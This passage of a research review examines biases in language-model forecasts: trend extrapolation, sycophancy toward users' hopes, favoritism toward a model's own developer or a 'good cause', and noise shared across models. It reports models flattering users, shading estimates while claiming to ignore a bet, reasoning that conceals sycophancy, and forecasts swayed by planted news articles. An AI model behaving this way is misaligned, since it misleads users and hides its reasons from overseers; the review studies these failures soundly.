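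Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. They had not selected these seasons for a break in the trend. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. It was also negative for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those episodes because the growth had stopped. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

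This happened because more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth, while their 10th percentile hardly moved. Their upper percentiles were still usually too low. A 90th percentile should exceed the outcome 90% of the time, but in the 16-week measles forecasts it did so only 21% of the time on average, with more capable models coming closer to 90%.

More capable models could come closer to 90% and still score worse because CRPS depends on the size of the errors as well as their number. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 times the error if the forecast is too high and 0.9 times the error if it is too low. Suppose ten outbreaks each end with 1,000 cases. One model sets its 90th percentile at 1,100 for six of them and 900 for the other four, so its forecast exceeds the outcome 60% of the time and its average penalty is 42. Another model sets its 90th percentile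 at 1,100 for eight, 900 for one and a million for the last. Its forecast exceeds the outcome exactly 90% of the time, but its average penalty is about 10,000.

A test with yes-or-no questions can miss this failure completely. Merrill and colleagues also had models forecast the course of a computer strategy game. On quantities prone to decline, such as a player's treasury or territory, more capable models had worse CRPS (correlation −0.51). The researchers then turned the same forecasts into probabilities that each quantity would exceed its median value, and more capable models had better Brier scores (+0.50). Once a forecast gives a high probability of passing a threshold, raising its 90th percentile from twice the threshold to a thousand times the threshold has little effect on the Brier score.

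Size and post-training both contributed. In a comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, post-training made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never did so when growth was linear. The models in this comparison continued a list of numbers instead of giving percentiles, so the result did not depend on how the researchers asked for forecasts.

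### A simpler task, with the opposite result

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models extrapolated more rationally than smaller ones. The models forecast the next values of a random process from a graph of 40 earlier values. Each value equalled a fixed fraction ρ of the previous value, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who forecasts 30 is behaving as if ρ were 0.6.

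The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were consistent with roughly the right ρ. Three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated ρ, as people do, especially when the true value was low. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models did better over short horizons and on straight-line growth. And in the experiment by Bini and colleagues, the large models overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead. The researchers infer ρ by taking a fifth root, which may exaggerate the error. If ρ is 0.2, the current value should have almost no influence five steps later. If a model gives it a weight of just 1%, the inferred ρ is 0.40.

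The studies also differ in how extrapolation affects the average forecast. In the random process, someone who overestimates ρ forecasts too high after high values and too low after low ones. These errors cancel across many series, so they would count mainly as noise under the covariance identity. In a set of growing epidemics, every trend is upward, so the same habit shifts all the forecasts in the same direction.

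### Attempts to remove the bias

Recalibration and reward training change bias together with the other components of error. The studies in this section tried to reduce bias alone by changing the prompt, with modest and uneven results.

*OptimismBench* warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and told it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding. The paper says this removed about a third of the model's Skew of 10, but that compares a change in one average with an excess in the sum of two answers. If both answers fell by 3.6 points, the sum fell by 7.2 and most of the excess disappeared. Even then, the warning might have made the model less accurate about success, because its combined estimate was already close to 50 before the warning.

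Merrill and colleagues added the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" for growth series. With this sentence, the correlation between capability and accuracy remained clearly negative for COVID-19 (−0.60) and hyperinflation (−0.50), but weakened from −0.67 to −0.26 for house prices. Telling the models that the measles data described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. These correlations are across models, so a weaker one does not by itself mean that the forecasts improved.

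Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but the models may have remembered how those outbreaks developed, which would be leakage rather than better judgement. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, although models asked directly about the episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

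Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors. On ten questions about beliefs, including tests of base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy, the share of rational answers rose by 3.3 percentage points, significant only at the 10% level. More detailed help did not work better. Giving the large models the general formula for the random process made their one-step forecasts more biased. On three questions about gambles, adding a summary of common human errors and an instruction to avoid them lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

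## Motivated and sycophantic bias

Sycophantic bias shifts a forecast toward what the user believes or hopes, by more than the user's belief justifies as evidence. Motivated bias shifts it toward a conclusion that the model or its assigned role favors, such as good news about the company that built the model.

### When an opinion is evidence

Users sometimes know things that a model does not, so a forecast that moves toward the user's opinion is not always sycophantic. Suppose a model gives a merger a 40% chance, and the user, who works at one of the two companies, says it will go through. Suppose also that employees say this in 60% of the cases where a merger goes through and in 30% of the cases where it fails. By Bayes' rule, the new forecast should be

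0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.57.

If the model answers 0.75, then 17 points of the increase are legitimate and 18 are sycophantic.

Hoping for an outcome is usually weaker evidence that it will happen than believing it will. If employees hope for a merger equally often whether or not it happens, their hopes should not change the forecast. Hopes are some evidence when people can influence the outcome, as when a runner hopes to finish a marathon, but they are easy to overweight. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

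One way to separate deference from updating is to vary how much the user seems to know. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), language models agreed with a user's wrong opinion on factual questions 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced made almost no difference (at most 4.4 percentage points for any model), although an advanced user's opinion should be better evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the test more precise by stating in the prompt that a source is right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. On a question with four options, an endorsement from a source that is right 20% of the time should make an answer slightly less likely, because random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

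### Comparing the shift with Bayes' rule

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in the probabilities that models give. It used three tasks, of which only one is forecasting. In that task, the model predicts how a conversation will end, for example by giving the probability that two people negotiating will reach a deal. In the other two, it judges whether an action is moral or socially acceptable.

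The model first estimates the probability of a deal without further evidence. The researchers then introduce a scenario, such as both speakers being willing to compromise, and the model estimates how likely that scenario is if the deal happens and if it does not. From these three numbers, the researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a deal that the model should give once it knows the scenario is true. They compare this with the model's answers to three prompts. The first only states the scenario, the second adds that a named stranger believes there will be a deal because of it, and the third attributes that belief to the user instead, with the words "I believe".

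The table shows how far each opinion moved the answers in log-odds, across all three tasks. The last column shows how the user's extra effect would change a 50% forecast.

| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra effect of the user's opinion | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
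| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |

The user's opinion affected every model more than a stranger's did. The difference was statistically significant for every model, but small for the two most capable. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made GPT-4o-mini look much more sycophantic, because most of its shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's.

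The comparison with a stranger is essential because the Bayesian calculation covers only the scenario. The researchers did not ask the models how often such a user is right, so the calculation does not count the user's opinion as evidence. The comparison corrects for this if the user and the stranger are equally well informed. A user who is taking part in the negotiation may know more, and some of the extra effect of the user's opinion would then be legitimate.

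The Bayesian answers are also an unreliable standard, because they are calculated from the models' own probabilities, which are inconsistent with one another. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap (root mean square) between the stated and the Bayesian answer was between 0.20 and 0.45, depending on the model. Adding the user's opinion changed this gap by between −0.03 and +0.06. The gap grew when the model's stated answer was already higher than the Bayesian one and usually shrank when it was lower. The increase was guaranteed, because Atwell and colleagues looked only at cases where the opinion raised the answer, and raising an answer that is already too high increases the error.

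The experiment also cannot show whether a doubtful user would have had an equal effect, because the user always expected the event to happen. A language model wrote the scenarios for two of the tasks, and two human annotators rated only 77% of the conversation scenarios as high quality. The results also depended on how the researchers obtained the models' answers. When they sampled five answers instead of taking the single most likely one, the extra effect on Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

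Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most Bayesian answers, using the same targets whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra effect of an opinion coming from the user rather than a stranger fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model had mostly stopped distinguishing between the two, and the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. Training the model instead to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers reduced the total to 0.70.

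### How sycophancy can look like noise

The BIN model has no separate term for sycophancy, so the effect appears as a change in bias, information or noise, depending on what users hope for. Suppose half the events happen, and a language model's readings have no bias, information of 0.36 and noise of 0.28. Now suppose it shifts each reading by 0.5 toward the answer the user hopes for, up for "yes" and down for "no". If hopes are evenly split and unrelated to the outcomes, these shifts work like the opposite errors on military and diplomatic questions in the earlier example. Bias and information do not change, but the noise δ rises by 0.25, from 0.28 to 0.53.

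Other patterns of hope lead to different diagnoses of the same behaviour:

| What users hope for | Change in bias | Change in information | Change in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "yes", half "no", unrelated to outcomes | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| All "yes" | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% "yes", unrelated to outcomes | +0.30 | 0 | +0.16 |
| The actual outcome, 70% of the time | 0 | +0.16 | +0.21 |

These figures describe the readings themselves. In the last row, information rises because a model that follows well-informed users moves toward the truth on average. Noise also rises because the model follows mistaken users just as far.

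The size of the damage depends little on the diagnosis. In both of the first two rows, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.230 to 0.257, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The remedies differ, though. If all users hope for "yes", subtracting a constant from the readings removes the error. If their hopes are split, no constant will help. Averaging many rollouts of the same prompt doesn't help in either case, because the same user's hope affects every rollout.

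### Asking under opposite views

We can expose the effect by asking the same question twice, once for a user who hopes for "yes" and once for a user who hopes for "no". If its neutral forecast is 50%, the model in the example will answer 73% to the first user and 27% to the second. Averaging the two forecasts removes the shift if it is equally large in both directions, which we can check by also asking a neutral version of the question.

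In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on current models with seven long-range forecasts, including a crewed Mars landing and a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, both by 2040. They asked each question neutrally, then as a believer and as a sceptic, each claiming to work in the field, and sampled 100 replies to each prompt. They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as half, because the forecast could rise by at most 40 points.

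Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts 1–7% of the way to 100% for the believer, but 22–34% of the way to 0% for the sceptic. If the neutral forecast were 60%, they would give the believer 60–63% and the sceptic 40–47%. With equal numbers of believers and sceptics, shifts like these would lower the average forecast and make forecasts more variable, so a BIN analysis would show both bias and noise. DeepSeek moved its forecasts 46–51% of the way in either direction, which would turn 60% into about 79% for the believer and 31% for the sceptic.

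Some of this movement could be legitimate, because a neuroscientist's view on Alzheimer's treatments is evidence. But to justify DeepSeek's shifts, a specialist's opinion would have to multiply or divide the odds by about three. That seems too much for one anonymous specialist, given that the model has presumably read what many others think. The results do not show how common such shifts are, because the researchers chose these seven questions after earlier tests had shown movement in both directions. The events are also unresolved, so nobody knows which answers were more accurate.

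The benchmark also includes a question that shows why testing with only one user's view is not enough. A user who is about to invest in an AI company asks for the probability that the "AI bubble" will burst within five years. A lower answer would suit the investor, but sycophancy cannot fully explain it, because in earlier tests every model also gave a lower answer to a short seller, who would profit from a crash.

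### What written reasoning conceals

Reasoning before answering usually makes models less sycophantic. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on about 3,100 questions with correct answers and a similar number with no correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Each prompt contained no suggestion, one from the user, or one from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often models adopted a wrong suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without one.

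| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adopted more wrong suggestions when it reasoned. Models were easier to sway when their original answer was wrong or the question had no correct answer. Forecasting may resemble those cases more than arithmetic does, because a forecaster usually has weaker grounds for resisting a suggestion.

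When models reasoned and still gave sycophantic answers, the reasoning often disguised the sycophancy. In three open models, the most common pattern on questions with correct answers was to argue for one option, or for none, and then switch abruptly to the suggested one. Some answers reached the suggestion through calculation errors or invented facts. On the moral and social questions, the models typically gave only the advantages of the suggested option. Any one of these errors could be an ordinary mistake, so a reader who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the suggestion caused it.

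Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found similar gaps in the reasoning behind forecasts. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, which answers questions using news articles in the prompt and states its confidence as a probability. Removing one article at a time moved that probability by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the original prompt. The reasoning disclosed the influence of false evidence more reliably. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

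A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, then estimated whether the model's answer was correct. Across both experiments, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning showed no sign of the missing article.

The 23% figure may overstate how much the reasoning concealed. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so sampling alone could cause some shifts of more than five points. The study measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which could miss a small but important edit. The experiments also changed the evidence, not the user's opinion, so they do not measure sycophancy. Researchers could use the same kind of probe to compare prompts from users with opposite hopes, though they would first have to show that it works on such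 prompts.

Reasoning may correct sycophancy less in forecasts than it did in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. If a user's hope influences that first answer, later reasoning may do little to change it.

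### Favoring a cause or a company

Language models do not seem to reproduce the politically motivated reasoning found in humans. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models that had no assigned persona, and did not find the human pattern. The evidence is better that models favor good causes and their own developers.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The good side was above the threshold in some prompts and below it in others. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so if the bet had no effect, estimates would fall on the good side half the time.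 Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

Claude models often revised an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models more often acknowledged that they were aiming for an estimate that would make the good cause win. The user may also have wanted the good cause to win, so this experiment does not fully separate motivated bias from sycophancy.

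Betley and colleagues' forecasting questions about AI companies better separate motivated bias from sycophantic bias. In one, a user considering an investment in a named company asks for the chance that the AI bubble will burst within five years. The user has the same hope whichever company the prompt names, so a difference between companies cannot come from pleasing the user. The other question quotes a sceptical post that tags a company, then asks for the chance that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2035. The table shows how many percentage points the average answer changed when the company was the model's own instead of another.

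| Model | AI bubble bursts | AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

A lower answer to the bubble question and a higher answer to the AGI question are good news for the company. The Claude models leaned toward Anthropic on both, the GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. On the bubble question, a model might reasonably have considered whether the named company would survive a crash. That reason does not apply to the AGI question, which asked about success by any company.

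The gaps varied with the wording. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap on the bubble question was one point in one version and five in another, and most of Gemini's gap on the AGI question came from a single version. The gaps are also small as forecasting errors go. If Claude Opus 4.7's other answers were exactly right, a shift of 6.5 points would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.004. Neither question has resolved, so the experiment shows that the answers are inconsistent but not which are wrong.

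Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal this bias. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their forecast. On the AGI question, they usually didn't mention one.

Tests of associations and evaluations find stronger or more widespread favoritism, but they do not measure forecasts. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with positive words and a rival's with negative words in 87–98% of choices. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when it was tested through the programming interface, without an instruction identifying it. The preference returned when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and when they told it that it was a rival, it favored the rival almost every time. The preference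 followed the assigned identity and extended to the companies behind the models.

*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) finds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justify. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some but not all companies' models downplay their creators' controversies. This evidence bears only indirectly on forecasting, because a model could do either of these things and still give unbiased probabilities about the company's future.

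Direct tests for motivated or sycophantic bias in predictions with known outcomes are rare, and the clearest one found no favoritism. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five models predicted how much different ideas, some of them their own, would improve a machine-learning system. After adjusting for each model's general tendency to predict too high or too low, a model rated its own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models rated them (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). This is good evidence against a large preference for a model's own ideas, but the study did not test whether models favor a company or defer to a user.

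The conversation task in *BASIL* comes closest to testing sycophancy against real outcomes, since its datasets record how each conversation ended. But *BASIL* compares the models' answers with one another and with Bayes' rule, not with how the conversations ended. No published study appears to have tested company loyalty on resolved forecasts about AI companies. Such a test could use questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, such as whether a company released a product by a given date. It could ask each question several times, varying which outcome the user hopes for and which identity the model is assigned. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show whether any shifts made them less accurate, and by how much.

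## Noise, and errors that models share

Many things unrelated to the outcome can shift a model's forecast, including the user's hopes, random sampling, the wording of the question and the choice of news articles. Different models may share some of these errors.

### Where the noise comes from

Repeated runs of a prompt differ partly because of random sampling. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes: searches can return different pages, and the software that runs a model can give slightly different results for identical inputs, which users generally can't prevent.

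Changing a prompt's wording can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In a labelling task, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the average answer by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions that had the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms shifted it by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared prompts that described the same odds as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The advice differed more between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of either one.

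Articles in the prompt are another source of shared errors. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) planted false articles in a news archive that three small models searched before forecasting. The forecasts moved further when there were more planted articles or when they ranked higher in the search results, but the claimed publisher made no difference. Ten reprints of one agency story might have a similar effect without an attacker. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, some of the harm that recent news did to forecasts came from models fixating on rumours.

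The small, older models in *Anchors in the Machine* reacted to irrelevant numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews newer studies with conflicting results on whether stronger models still do. In one, reasoning models were less affected in price negotiations. In another, stronger GPT models were still affected when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

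Running the same prompt again reveals only some of this noise:

| Source of noise | How to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Run the same prompt again |
| Varying search results | Repeat the search as well |
| Order and choice of articles | Shuffle or replace the articles |
| Wording | Ask the question in other words |
| Irrelevant cues | Change or remove the cue |

Aitchison and colleagues, for example, collected the evidence once and gave every model the same prompt, so their repeated runs could not show how much the search affected the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging over runs and wordings reduces the variation they cause, but the effect of using a particular model shrinks only if researchers average over several models.

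### Checking forecasts against one another

Some errors show up when a model answers logically related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests for these errors using ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and two wordings of one question should get the same answer. Similarly, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens should equal the probability that both happen.

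They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite the probability *p*′, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *p*′)) + √((1 − *p*)*p*′)).

If two forecasts should add up to 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as their threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 in total, but they give a profit of 0.057 because a difference of that size matters more near 0 and 1.

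On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule about opposites in 58% of cases and the rule about wordings in 56%. But the model answers each version of a question in a separate run, so sampling noise alone can cause a violation.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search ten times on 1,587 questions and on related questions that another model had written. They compared the inconsistencies in a single run with those in the ten-run average. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the squared error that comes from sampling and none of the stable error, so the drop in inconsistency shows how much of it was sampling noise.

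| Probabilities that should add up to 100% | Squared error, one run | Squared error, mean of ten | Share due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 | 85% |
| Three or more options, exactly one of which must happen | 0.224 | 0.176 | 24% |

Most of the inconsistency between opposites was therefore sampling noise, while most of the inconsistency between several options stayed the same from run to run. One possible reason is hedging toward 50%. Suppose four options each have a 25% chance, and a model moves every answer halfway to 50%. It gives each option 37.5% on every run, for a total of 150%. With an event and its opposite, as in the earlier example of the hedger, the total stays at 100%.

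Models can be more consistent when the related outcomes belong to one event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave consistent probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning a title, and to rising thresholds, such as increasingly high bitcoin prices.

Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster who always answers 50% would also pass several of the consistency tests.

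Making forecasts logically consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove inconsistencies and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts on related questions, it removed every inconsistency, but its Brier score worsened by 4%. A smaller model that they trained to compare the forecasts and the reasoning behind them improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But a version given only ten runs of the same question improved it by 8.9%, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on the logical relations between questions.

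### Why averaging helps

Suppose *n* forecasts of a question each contain noise with variance *s*², and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of *r*. The variance of the summed noise consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Taking the mean divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

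The table shows how much of the original noise variance remains.

| Forecasts averaged | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With a correlation *r* of 0.8, averaging any number of forecasts removes at most a fifth of the noise, and averaging two removes a tenth. For runs of one model, *r* is the share of the noise that repeats in every run. In the earlier example, where sampling noise and repeated noise were both 0.14, *r* is 0.5.

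Sampling noise is independent between runs, so averaging five runs removes 80% of what it adds to the Brier score, and averaging ten removes 90%. This fits the results of Alur and colleagues, whose Brier scores improved sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen. On 498 ForecastBench questions, one run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. By the formula, unlimited runs would have reached about 0.1135. The GPT-5.1 forecaster in the study by Yuan and colleagues improved from 0.152 to 0.142 with ten runs, and would have reached about 0.141 with unlimited runs. Sampling noise therefore made up only about 4% of a single run's Brier score in the first system and 7% in the second.

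Runs may agree on a forecast only because the question is easy, so agreement alone doesn't show that the forecast is reliable. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of quarterly returns, each the average of seven investment approaches that all used Gemini models. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the 25% of cases where the approaches differed least and 21.1 in the 25% where they differed most. Predicting no change in price gave errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points for the same groups. The approaches had agreed more about stable assets but had not forecast them any better than this baseline. The data come from Ramdowar's own company and cover only four overlapping periods.

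### Do different models make the same errors?

If different models shared all their noise, consulting several would be no better than consulting one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* argues that this is nearly true. It asked three older models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but could not search the web. The study defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome.

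| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 |

All three models leaned toward "yes" and were much less accurate than the Metaculus community, which scored 0.084. Their errors had a correlation of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. The paper concludes that the models are "a single oracle with noise".

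It then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it compared the community's forecasts before and after the launch. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but also toward the truth. Once the study adjusted for the movement toward the truth, the remaining pull toward the models was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), which is indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not rule out a modest influence. The correlation between human and model biases by topic fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards, but that change could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.92).

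### The outcome inside the error

The correlation of 0.77 does not show that the models share noise, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve "yes". Their forecasts vary around 50%, with independent noise of variance 0.02. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, so each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.27, and the covariance between their errors is 0.25. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.27 = 0.93, even though their noise is independent.

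The paper also converts its correlation into an effective number of independent models, about 1.3, though the averaging formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. Both numbers are misleading here, because the same calculation would count the two forecasters with independent noise as 1.04 forecasters, even though averaging their forecasts would halve their noise.

Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The published biases, Brier scores and correlations imply that the forecasts of any two models typically differed by 25 to 29 points (root mean square). They also imply that the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best single model's score (0.161) and the models' average score (0.175). The models therefore did not behave like a single forecaster, although some of the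 differences may reflect leakage, if one model remembered an outcome that another did not.

To check for leakage, the paper repeated its analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But many of those questions were probably easy rather than leaked, because the Metaculus community, which forecast before the outcomes were known, had a Brier score of about 0.04 on the removed questions and 0.100 on the rest. The filter also keeps questions whose outcomes leaked to only one or two of the models.

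### Measuring shared noise

The covariance identity from the second section suggests a better measure. Write *F*₁ and *F*₂ for two models' forecasts, *Y* for the outcome, and *C* for the average covariance between the forecasts and the outcome. Then

covariance of the errors = [Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂) − *C*] + [Var(*Y*) − *C*].

The second bracket is missing information. The first measures shared noise, because it is the part of the agreement between forecasts that information about the outcome does not explain. Dividing the first bracket by the models' average noise, Var(*F*) − *C*, gives the correlation *r* for the averaging formula. In the example of the two ignorant forecasters, *r* is zero, as it should be. The measure counts shared overconfidence as shared noise, and it can be negative if the models have different evidence.

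In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors had an average variance of about 0.16 and an average covariance of about 0.13. The covariance combines shared noise with missing information, and the paper does not report the figures needed to separate them.

Other studies avoid part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. This measure does not work for yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong always agree. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the absolute errors of models with those of the market price and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41. Absolute errors depend less on the shared outcome when forecasts are near 50%. The study did not compare models with one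 another.

Comparing runs of one model with runs of different models on the same questions is more informative, because the questions are equally hard in both comparisons. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small models on a quiz about common misconceptions. The correlation in whether answers were right was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Training models to give answers that people or other models prefer made their errors more alike. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80. These were factual questions, so the numbers may not apply to forecasts.

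*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) split the variation in scores that models gave to texts into differences between texts (34%), consistent differences between models (33%), and a remainder specific to particular combinations of model and text (32%). A fuller analysis of forecasts might split the variation in the same way, with questions in place of texts. Consistent differences between models would indicate differences in bias, while the remainder would include noise that other models do not share. Differences between questions would combine information with shared noise, so researchers would need the outcomes to separate them. No published study appears to have done this analysis for forecasts by different language models.

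### When to add runs, prompts or models

Running a prompt several times is worthwhile when the model's answers vary widely, but about five runs are usually enough. If the runs already agree, any remaining noise must come from something they share, so it is better to change the prompt. A forecaster can reword or reverse the question, shuffle the articles or search again. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Varying the sampling temperature lowered the correlation by about as much but made the answers less accurate.

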